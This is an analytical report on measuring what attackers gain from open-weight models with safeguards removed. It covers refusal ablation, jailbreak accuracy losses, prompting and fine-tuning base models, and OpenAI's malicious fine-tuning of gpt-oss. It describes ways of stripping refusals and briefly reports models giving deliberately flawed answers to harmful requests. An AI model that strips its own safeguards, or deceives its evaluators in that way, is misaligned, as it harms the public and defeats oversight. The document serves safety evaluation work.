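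Losses are larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that each have a popular but wrong answer. Arditi and colleagues noticed this in 2024, and it still holds for newer models. One widely used ablated copy of a 27-billion-parameter model scores 0.7 points below its original on MMLU but 5.8 and 6.9 points below on two versions of TruthfulQA. Nobody has established why, but the questions may be close to subjects that models learn to refuse, or ablation may make a model more likely to agree with common beliefs.

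Arithmetic scores vary most. In Young's 2025 study, changes on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. One ablation method lowered three models' scores by 0.2, 4.5 and 18.8 points. The third model gained 1.5 points when Young used a different method. A mistake in an early step can spoil the final answer, which may be why small changes to the weights affect GSM8K scores more than MMLU scores. Young also suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share parts of the network. Each result comes from a single run, but the largest loss is far greater than the test's margin of error, which is under 3 points.

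The damage matters to an attacker only if it affects the skills that the harmful task requires. A variant with poor arithmetic may still write persuasive phishing messages. Young also cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which ablation made a model much more willing to comply with unsafe requests but only slightly better at security tasks. Its unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on security tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

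Removal can also change how a model makes judgements. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave two models and their ablated versions the same briefings on 60 Polish companies and had them predict whether each share price would rise or fall over the next week. Over 18 weeks and 21,600 predictions, the ablated versions forecast a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one pair and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words of doubt when explaining their own weaknesses, although the numerical confidence they stated fell slightly in one and rose in the other.

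None of the original models refused to make any of these predictions, so the shift cannot come from answering questions the originals had declined. No version predicted better than chance. An attacker who relied on a modified model to judge whether a plan would work could get a more optimistic answer than the original would have given, but predicting share prices is very different from judging a plan, and nobody seems to have tested models on the latter.

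Fafuła's study also shows how easily a paired test can go wrong. One ablated model came with an outdated file for formatting instructions, which garbled the prompt. Fafuła discarded those results and reran the model with the right file. An earlier pilot had compared two models compressed with different software, and its main finding did not hold in a cleaner comparison. Evaluators who download a variant instead of making their own need to check that both models receive exactly the same text.

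### Publishing both results

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) argues that developers should publish test results both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards estimates what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights, while testing with them shows whether they work in ordinary use. To test without safeguards, a developer can use a helpful-only model, an internal version that does not refuse requests. If normal training produces no such version, the developer has to make one, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

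The two results lead to four recommendations:

| | The released model reliably refuses | The released model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Without safeguards, it lacks dangerous ability** | Probably safe to offer as a service or as open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Without safeguards, it has dangerous ability** | May be safe as a monitored service; keep the weights private and protect them from theft | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

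If a developer publishes only refusal results, readers can't tell what the model is capable of once its safeguards are removed. For an open-weight release, that capability matters more than whether the model refuses, because anyone can remove the refusals.

Bowen and colleagues tried the scheme on four closed models. They had no access to versions that didn't refuse, so they estimated knowledge from the released models' answers to WMDP's chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. They turned some of those questions into openly dangerous requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but o1 complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests and GPT-4o with 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 55% and 45% on knowledge, and complied about as rarely as o1.

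If the limit were 60% accuracy, o1 might be acceptable as a protected service, while GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release. The other two might be safe even with open weights. If the limit were 80%, all four could be acceptable. Bowen and colleagues present these figures as an illustration. With 39 requests, the margin of error on GPT-4o's compliance is about 16 points, and a multiple-choice chemistry score is a weak basis for deciding to publish a model's weights. The example shows how much the conclusion depends on the chosen limit, which cannot be derived from either measurement.

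Few developers had published results both with and without safeguards when Bowen and colleagues reviewed their reports in March 2025. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how often it still refused or report the corresponding results with safeguards. Google reported only on models with safeguards. Meta addressed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1 in a single sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. In another Meta study, on cybersecurity, models described as having no guardrails still refused some requests, so the results may have understated what the models could do.

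If testing shows that a model cannot do anything dangerous even without refusals, a developer may see no need to test the refusals before releasing it. Bowen and colleagues argue that the developer should still find out now whether its safeguards work, because it will probably use similar ones on its next model, which may be more dangerous. This is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker reason to delay releasing a model that poses little risk.

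Critics also doubt that tests can find everything a model is able to do. Bowen and colleagues agree, and recommend treating the result without safeguards as a minimum and leaving a margin for abilities the evaluators failed to bring out. The result with safeguards is also a minimum, since attackers may find ways around them that the evaluators did not try. The difference between two minimums is not itself a minimum, so the measured gap can be wrong in either direction. It will be too large if evaluators test the variant hard but make little effort to get past the original's refusals, and too small if they do the opposite. Readers can allow for this if evaluators publish the two results separately and describe how much effort went into each.

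A version without refusals is also a target for theft, so Bowen and colleagues would limit access to it and keep it under tight security. If publishing the full results would be dangerous, they suggest that developers publish only whether the model crossed set thresholds and give the details to a government body such as an AI safety institute. They also want such bodies to be able to run their own tests on the version without refusals. Once an open-weight model's weights are public, outside researchers can remove the refusals and repeat the test without needing permission.

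## Comparing with jailbreaking and with the base model

A safety-removed variant adds little if a jailbroken original or a public base model already gives answers that are just as good.

### What a jailbreak costs

People who develop jailbreaks usually report how often their methods get past a refusal. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found that the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They saw the same with several other jailbreaks and began to suspect that jailbreaks make models less capable.

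When an ordinary model answers a jailbroken harmful request poorly, it may be either unwilling or unable to do better. Souly and colleagues therefore tested whether jailbreaks reduce a model's ability in two experiments where willingness played no part. They applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless MMLU questions with jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to lower answer quality the most.

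An attacker can try several jailbreaks and use the best answer. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, and most scored below 0.3 out of 1 on their grader. When they took the best answer to each harmful request from all 37, the score was 0.95. To benefit from this, an attacker has to recognise the best answer, which is hard in a field they don't know.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, turned the idea into a measure:

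jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Normal accuracy is how often the model is right when it has no reason to refuse. Jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions on which the jailbreak works, so the jailbreak tax measures the quality of the answers separately from the number of refusals.

Suppose a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%. The jailbreak tax, the fraction of accuracy lost, is (0.90 − 0.60) / 0.90, or one third. If the jailbreak works 80% of the time, the attacker gets correct answers to 0.80 × 0.60 = 48% of the questions. A variant with its safeguards removed that answers 95% of questions and keeps its 90% accuracy gives correct answers to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

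An attacker can close part of this gap by asking again. If a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, two attempts raise the attacker's share from 0.48 to 0.576, and further attempts bring it close to 0.60. The rest is harder to recover, because an attacker can see a refusal but may not notice a wrong answer.

### Making models refuse harmless questions

Judging a harmful answer takes expertise, and researchers outside the developer seldom have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They took 1,000 biology questions from WMDP and 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and either instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on the subject. The 70-billion-parameter model refused more than 95% of the mathematics problems under either method.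 They used the same model's accuracy before this treatment as the baseline.

The researchers could not retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model from Anthropic, so they relied on the safeguards it already had. They reworded school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs, and the model refused 93% of them. To check that the rewording had not made the problems harder, they also wrote a version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

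The researchers tested eight types of jailbreak. The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92% on mathematics, and jailbreaks that worked about equally often could differ greatly in how much they reduced accuracy. In one case, a jailbroken model worked in detail through a problem about drug traffickers' earnings but arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. Some jailbreaks got past Claude 3.5 Haiku's safeguards more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

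The Llama models lost almost no accuracy when they were fine-tuned to answer again, so their ability had survived the refusal training and the jailbreaks caused the drop in accuracy. This result also suggests that a variant can keep the accuracy that a jailbreak loses. However, Nikolić and colleagues were undoing refusals they had only just added, and they fine-tuned the models on correct answers to the same kind of question.

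Other fine-tuned variants have lost much more. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, searched for the fine-tuning that made Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, score highest for harmfulness. The model's accuracy on a difficult general-knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) also reports broad damage from fine-tuning on examples. Models trained by a reward-based method had a different fault. They attempted every request, including those they could not fulfil, and made up facts about things that do not exist. Refusal ablation caused less of this, though the effect varied between models. A comparison with jailbreaking is fair only if the evaluators have made the variant well.

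The tax also depends on the kind of question. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally answered 79% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly, and would get 25% right by guessing. Even if a jailbreak wiped out everything the model knew about biology, the tax would be only about 68%. School mathematics problems have no options to guess from, which may partly explain why the largest losses appeared there.

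A low tax can also be misleading when a jailbreak rarely works. One of the jailbreaks that best preserved accuracy worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. The formula compares accuracy on those questions with normal accuracy on the whole set, so it underestimates the tax if the jailbreak worked mainly on easy questions. Evaluators can avoid this by calculating both accuracies on the same questions.

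### Newer models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models lost about as much capability when jailbroken as smaller ones, but the largest model they tested was Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and report that the more capable ones lost less.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to questions from five science benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked safeguards in real use. For each combination of jailbreak, model and benchmark, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. They measured normal accuracy in the same way, but without a jailbreak. The average loss of accuracy was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its maximum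 thinking effort, the strongest. The table gives the accuracy of both models in per cent.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
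| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 20.4 percentage points and Opus 4.6 lost an average of 7.1. Two thirds of Opus's loss came from CloningScenarios. On the other four benchmarks, Opus lost an average of only 2.9 points.

Jailbreaks hurt reasoning more than recall. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where working through a question before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP-Bio, where it barely helps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling a complicated jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small mistakes then build up from step to step. They did not test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in other ways.

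The choice of jailbreaks may explain some of the disagreement with Nikolić and colleagues. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the request, and weaker models often failed to work out the question. Opus 4.5 could read some disguised requests that Haiku 4.5 could not. Nikolić and colleagues used mostly other types of jailbreak, on the older Llama models. But Zhu and colleagues saw losses from undisguised jailbreaks drop sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up, so the age and ability of the Llama models probably matter too.

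An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to the few that still work. Most of the 28 no longer get past the filters that Anthropic runs alongside its stronger models. The best one got past them on 92–100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. With so few requests, a measured rate of 92% is compatible with a true rate of about 75%. Some of the more complicated jailbreaks also got past the filters on more than half of the requests, but they reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks weakening a model when they argue that it is safe to release.

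### Where a variant still has the advantage

For a capable model, removing the refusals adds little accuracy over a good jailbreak. A perfect removal would recover the 7.1 points that Opus 4.6 loses on average when jailbroken, but refusal ablation itself often lowers accuracy by a point or two. The same operation on a model like Haiku 4.5 could recover about 20 points. Nobody outside Anthropic can alter either model, so these figures only indicate what to expect from open-weight models of similar ability.

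Small losses of accuracy matter more in long tasks. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. A relative loss of 7.7% lowers this to 83%. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of getting all ten steps right falls from 35% to 16%.

In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 on 30 open-ended biology tasks of this kind. The model worked as a research agent that could call tools and delegate work to other copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks lowered the score by 40% on average, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on single questions. The helpful-only version had no refusals to overcome, so its score without a jailbreak is a fair guide to what a variant of the same model could do.

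The 40% figure could be too high or too low. Individual jailbreaks reduced accuracy by anywhere from 1.7% to 75.6%. The researchers had to adapt them for an agent, and an attacker who put more work into adapting them might lose less accuracy. But the agent often dropped the disguise partway through a task, which a provider's monitoring system would probably have detected. Keeping the disguise up throughout could reduce accuracy further.

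A variant is also more reliable than a jailbreak. It answers most requests at the first attempt, while a jailbreak may need several and can stop working when the provider updates its filters. An attacker using a variant also avoids a provider's monitoring and bans, but so does someone who jailbreaks an open-weight original on their own machine. Removing the safeguards would give that person only more reliability and any accuracy lost to the jailbreak.

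Many attackers will be choosing between different models. At maximum thinking effort, jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Claude model, did without a jailbreak. If the best open-weight model were only as good as Sonnet 4.5, a variant of it would give worse answers than jailbroken Opus 4.6. An attacker with a working jailbreak might therefore do better with the closed model for a few answers, but might prefer the weaker variant for weeks of help, because each request to a provider is another chance of being caught.

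### Errors that harmless questions miss

The evidence that the jailbreak tax is shrinking comes from testing one developer's closed models on multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Zhu and colleagues expect other developers' models to follow the same trend but did not test any. Their questions were also harmless, and they assume that a jailbreak reduces accuracy by the same amount on harmful requests.

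That assumption may be wrong for some models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle errors that make it useless. The behaviour varies unpredictably, even within one family of models, and more capable models are better at it. Harmless questions would not trigger it, so if a jailbroken model stops refusing openly but still gives such answers to harmful requests, the tax measured on harmless questions will be too low.

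Some anecdotal evidence also suggests that jailbroken answers are weaker on the most extreme subjects. A commenter with experience of testing for dangerous capabilities wrote under *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 LessWrong forum post, that a jailbroken model usually gives a weaker answer than a fine-tuned one. The commenter had seen this with requests about mass killing and much less with ordinary crime, but had no data to publish.

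It is unclear whether removing refusals would also remove deliberate errors. If removal stops only open refusals, a variant might make the same errors as a jailbroken original. Evaluators could check by giving both models harmful tasks with verifiable results, which are easiest to find in cybersecurity. Nikolić and colleagues propose that developers give researchers access to unrestricted versions of their models for this purpose.

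### When the alternative is a base model

A base model may continue a question instead of answering it. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual failures as repeating the question, inventing more questions, supplying background, and giving a simplistic answer. Some people had taken these failures as a safeguard against misuse, and Wang and colleagues set out to test that assumption.

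The researchers put 240 harmful questions, on subjects such as fraud, malware and hate speech, to five base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. When asked directly, the three Llama 2 models scored between 3.5 and 4 for relevance but about 2 each for depth and detail. With carefully prepared prompts, the average over all five qualities rose to between 3.8 and 4.3, depending on the model. The chat versions of the same models averaged between 3.0 and 3.9 after being fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

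This comparison favours the base models, because the fine-tuned models received only the plain question. The averages are also a poor guide to usefulness. With one of the other prompting methods, the largest Llama 2 model scored 1.22 for relevance but averaged 3.29 overall, higher than when the researchers asked directly. Its answers were clear and accurate but had little to do with the request.

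The scores for detail are more informative. The largest Llama 2 base model scored 2.02 when asked directly and 3.30 with prepared prompts, while the fine-tuned chat version scored 2.28. For common crimes, good prompting seems to have made these 2023 base models about as helpful as the fine-tuned version. It is less certain that prompting would do the same for a technical procedure, because GPT-4 judged the factual accuracy of the answers and no expert checked it.

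Base models also refuse more often than their training would suggest. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Zahraei and colleagues found almost no refusals in base models, but they asked about public opinion.

Some of these refusals probably come from the pretraining text. Developers filter out unsafe material and add examples of instructions, and web text now includes chatbot output. Chatbot output cannot be the whole explanation, because one of the three models, Llama 1, predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were often short statements that it did not understand or could not help, which are common online. The test counted stock phrases, so it could not always distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability.

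The wording around a request can also change how often a base model refuses. In a follow-up test, another base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain question-and-answer format, but all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful AI assistant. An evaluator who uses the chat version's usual prompt could therefore underestimate what an attacker can get from the base model and overstate what the variant adds.

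Hossain and colleagues compared base and instruction-trained versions of the same models before and after tampering, using the StrongREJECT score for harmful answers. Before tampering, the base version of Mistral-7B scored 0.31 and the instruction-trained version scored 0.64. The researchers read ten answers from each to find out why. Four of the base model's answers were incoherent, compared with one of the instruction-trained model's. The smallest Llama 3 base model merely continued the request in nine of its ten answers. A base model may therefore score low on harmfulness because it follows instructions poorly, which may offer little protection against someone who can prompt it well.

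An attacker can also fine-tune a base model to answer. Hossain and colleagues applied the same tampering methods to both versions of several models. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score after malicious tampering, as graded by a small model trained to reproduce the original grader's scores.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
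| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Instruction training made the tampered Llama models more harmful and the tampered Qwen models less harmful. After tampering, the base and instruction-trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused equally often, but the instruction-trained version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. The tampered instruction-trained Qwen models generally gave poorer answers than the tampered base versions, and the 4-billion-parameter one also refused more often.

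In both families, the difference between the two versions was only 0.03 at 8 billion parameters. If it stays that small in larger models, an attacker with the skill to fine-tune would do about as well starting from either version. Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, but only on the instruction-trained versions.

If the base model and the instruction-trained model are both public, making refusals harder to remove from the instruction-trained model will not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the base model instead. Evaluators should test a public base model with good prompts and again after fine-tuning, and use the better result as the baseline for anyone with the skill to do the same.

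## Estimating the worst case before release

Testing a model with its refusals removed shows only the minimum an attacker could get from it. The attacker can also train the model for the harmful task, give it a web browser or a programming terminal, and run it many times and keep the best attempt. Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary question-and-answer tests as a lower bound, and call testing after adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release.

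Developers had rarely estimated the worst case before releasing a model. For earlier open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Gemma, Meta and Google mainly estimated possible harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In August 2025, OpenAI published a study of what gpt-oss could do if a well-funded attacker retrained it.

### The attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect data in a dangerous field, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. A million dollars is about 5,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent to undo the safety training of Llama 2. Even this attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so they would still gain from its release.

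The researchers then gave the attacker some advantages that few real ones would have. They used OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Assembling some of the biology data also took more expertise than a novice would have, which they think helps find the upper limit of what a novice could gain. But a single profile can't represent every attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies the systematic description of likely attackers as a neglected part of misuse testing.

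The procedure, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, has two parts. Anti-refusal training rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. It cut refusals to nearly 0% without lowering the model's scores on general tests such as GPQA. Domain training then makes the model as capable as possible in one dangerous field. The researchers produced one version for biology and another for cybersecurity. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because gpt-oss was far from the "High" level there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

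The researchers expected targeted gains in the two fields but no dramatic change in general ability, since gpt-oss had already been trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. They published only an outline of the method and kept the altered weights private.

They compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. In biology they used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Jailbreaks usually reduce accuracy somewhat, so a real attacker would probably have got less. The comparison with o3 also served as a check on absolute risk, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". A retrained gpt-oss that scored lower than o3 would presumably be below "High" too. In biology the "High" threshold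 was close, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as "High".

### Why biology scores rose

For the biology version, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it biology questions and laboratory protocols to work on. They gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in protocols, the task on which it had trailed human experts most in early experiments. They measured the result with four tests.

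| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% (the experts' most common answer) | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% (expert at the 80th percentile) | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
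| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about developing a biological threat | About 20% | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing mistakes in procedures that are not online | Set by 12 experts with PhDs | Clearly better than all three |

The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It scored higher than the experts on Gryphon Free Response but was still worse than them at finding faults in protocols, despite the extra training.

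SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. The tests covered work with dangerous pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few specialists have. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included.

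Most of the improvement over the released gpt-oss came from removing refusals and from the browser. The effect of refusals was clearest on Gryphon Free Response, where the released model scored zero because it declined to answer. It rarely refused on the other three OpenAI tests, whose questions are mostly harmless. The researchers also tried using more computation per question, by having several copies of the model answer and taking the most common answer, but scores did not change on the two tests where they tried this.

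The study is also a rough test of data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in the gpt-oss pretraining text by about half, but had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. If the cut had removed much knowledge, o4-mini should have been better at biology. Wallace and colleagues gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as gpt-oss and found that the two models scored about the same.

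They suggest that an attacker may therefore not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. But they did not try this training, and elsewhere in the study they list restoring the filtered documents as a way to get more capability out of the model. The comparison involves only two models, which may differ in other ways, and a model can still learn a lot from half of a large body of text. O'Brien and colleagues found that stricter filtering worked better in language models, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) warns that fine-tuning may undo it in specialised protein models.

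### Why cybersecurity scores barely moved

The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. It had a browser and a terminal with security software, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions. They reserved the professional-level challenges for the final test. They also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack requires a sequence of steps. Four were rated easy and one medium.

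Domain training raised the score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. Every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges unless it had hints. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for comparison but expected a security professional to solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

The two changes that had helped in biology, removing refusals and training with a browser, could not help much on the cybersecurity tasks. The released gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so only a change in accuracy could open a safety gap. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and what it found online advanced the task only 4% of the time.

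Most failures came from weaknesses in carrying out long tasks on a computer and had little to do with security knowledge. The model waited on slow commands, ran out of time, mishandled its tools, ignored hints or dropped a promising approach too early. gpt-oss had already received extensive training on long computer tasks, so a few hundred security exercises were unlikely to fix these weaknesses.

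The researchers also tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. No method added more than four percentage points. They then asked how far sheer repetition could take an attacker, using the formula

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts were independent, α would be 1. When a model tends to fail in the same way each time, α is smaller and repetition helps less. For example, with p at 20%, an attacker needs 7 attempts to reach a 75% chance of success if α is 1, but 39 if α is 0.5. Fitting the formula to the gpt-oss results, the researchers estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. They consider that feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching published code for flaws.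 Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system would probably be caught or give up long before that many attempts.

### Does a small marginal risk follow?

Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss may add slightly to the biological ability available in open-weight models, without moving the frontier much, and that the marginal risk of releasing it is small. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained models did not reach "High". Whether the model stays below "High" depends only on how capable it is after an attacker's best efforts, while the marginal risk also depends on how capable rival models would be after similar efforts.

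The rivals did not get similar efforts. The researchers had no capacity to retrain every one of them, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is. But the researchers may not have found the best that gpt-oss could do either, which makes it look less dangerous. The two errors pull in opposite directions:

true lead = measured lead + further gain available from gpt-oss − further gain available from the rival

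As an invented example, suppose the retrained gpt-oss leads a rival by 4 points. If the same training would raise the rival's score by 6 points and gpt-oss could not be improved further, gpt-oss actually trails by 2 points. If a better-prepared attacker could gain another 10 points from gpt-oss and only 3 from the rival, its true lead is 11 points. The study does not provide the real figures.

In biology, the rival models' handicap is probably smaller than their lack of retraining suggests. Removing refusals and adding a browser produced most of the gain in gpt-oss, and the researchers gave the rivals a partial version of both. When the other models refused questions on Gryphon Free Response, the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what a browser would add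 to an open-weight model. Some of the handicap remains, since a jailbreak may reduce accuracy more than anti-refusal training would.

Wallace and colleagues also answer the objection. They expect most differences in the set-up to favour gpt-oss, so they reason that a rival that still scores higher really is more capable. That is a fair reply where a rival comes out level or ahead, but where gpt-oss leads, it doesn't establish how much of the lead is real. On TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss led clearly, the original model was also well ahead of the rivals, so malicious fine-tuning cannot account for the whole lead.

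The simplest comparison, which may also be the cleanest, is between the released gpt-oss without a browser and its rivals, because that condition is most like theirs. At least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. But this compares the models as released, so it doesn't show which one an attacker could improve most.

In cybersecurity, the researchers used o3 as their only baseline and tested no other open-weight models, on the grounds that even the most capable models OpenAI had released were well below "High". The argument that the marginal risk was small therefore depends on the retrained model being too weak to matter, whatever else was available. If a later model could complete the cyber ranges, that argument would fail, and the model's developer would need to test other open-weight models as well.

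The researchers list three shortcomings in their work without which gpt-oss might have done better. Their training data was small and uneven, with many cryptography exercises and no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their agents used simple tools, although other research had found that agents do better when software keeps track of their progress and lets them delegate work. And they did no further pretraining, which could matter where harm depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. An attacker would also have years to improve on the result, with methods nobody had in August 2025.

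The measurements are also noisy, with some margins of error several percentage points wide, especially in cybersecurity. The virology test that SecureBio used had 101 questions, so a score of 50% would have a margin of about 10 points. Averaging over four tests narrows the margin, but a lead of 3 to 5 points is still modest evidence of a difference. Most of the tests were also harmless proxies for single steps where an attacker is likely to get stuck.

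Scores also leave out practical differences that Wallace and colleagues mention, such as how easy a model is to run and retrain and how often it makes things up. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single processor. An attacker might well choose it over an equally accurate rival that needed a whole server, but comparing their accuracy would show no uplift.

On balance, the study gives reasonable support to a narrow claim, that gpt-oss added little biology capability beyond the open-weight models people could already download in August 2025. The researchers call their results noisy and say developers should also weigh absolute risk, in case small increases in risk add up to a dangerous level. Their conclusion has also become a little more reserved. In the August 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. For the 2026 International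 Conference on Learning Representations, they replaced this with a statement that they believe the net new harm from releasing it is limited.

### Who has run such tests since

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. They checked the documentation of ten models released between January and October 2025, each the most downloaded from its developer. Only the documentation for OpenAI's model mentioned tests after tampering. The reports on Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.5 did not, although their developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

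There is also no standard for what such a test should include. Casper and colleagues point out that compressing a model or merging it with another can weaken its safeguards, just as fine-tuning can, and that modest changes sometimes raise its ability well above what the developer advertised. They worry that without common tests, developers will be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations but fail against a determined attacker.

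Public examples from 2026 are hard to find. Government institutes in the United States and Britain tested some of the year's strongest open-weight models, but their published assessments describe the models with their trained refusals still in place.

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.AI released in June. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) states that CAISI tested no version of any model whose built-in safeguards had been removed. CAISI did turn off the separate filters that normally surround the American closed models, so that refusals would interfere less with measuring ability. It calls its findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards a lower bound, because they measure only what a user can get through prompting.

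Removing GLM-5.2's refusals would have changed little for some cybersecurity work, because the model refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working attack on a known software flaw. But it refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. Public jailbreaks tended to make its answers to those requests less detailed, so a variant with its refusals removed might give an attacker more help than a jailbreak would.

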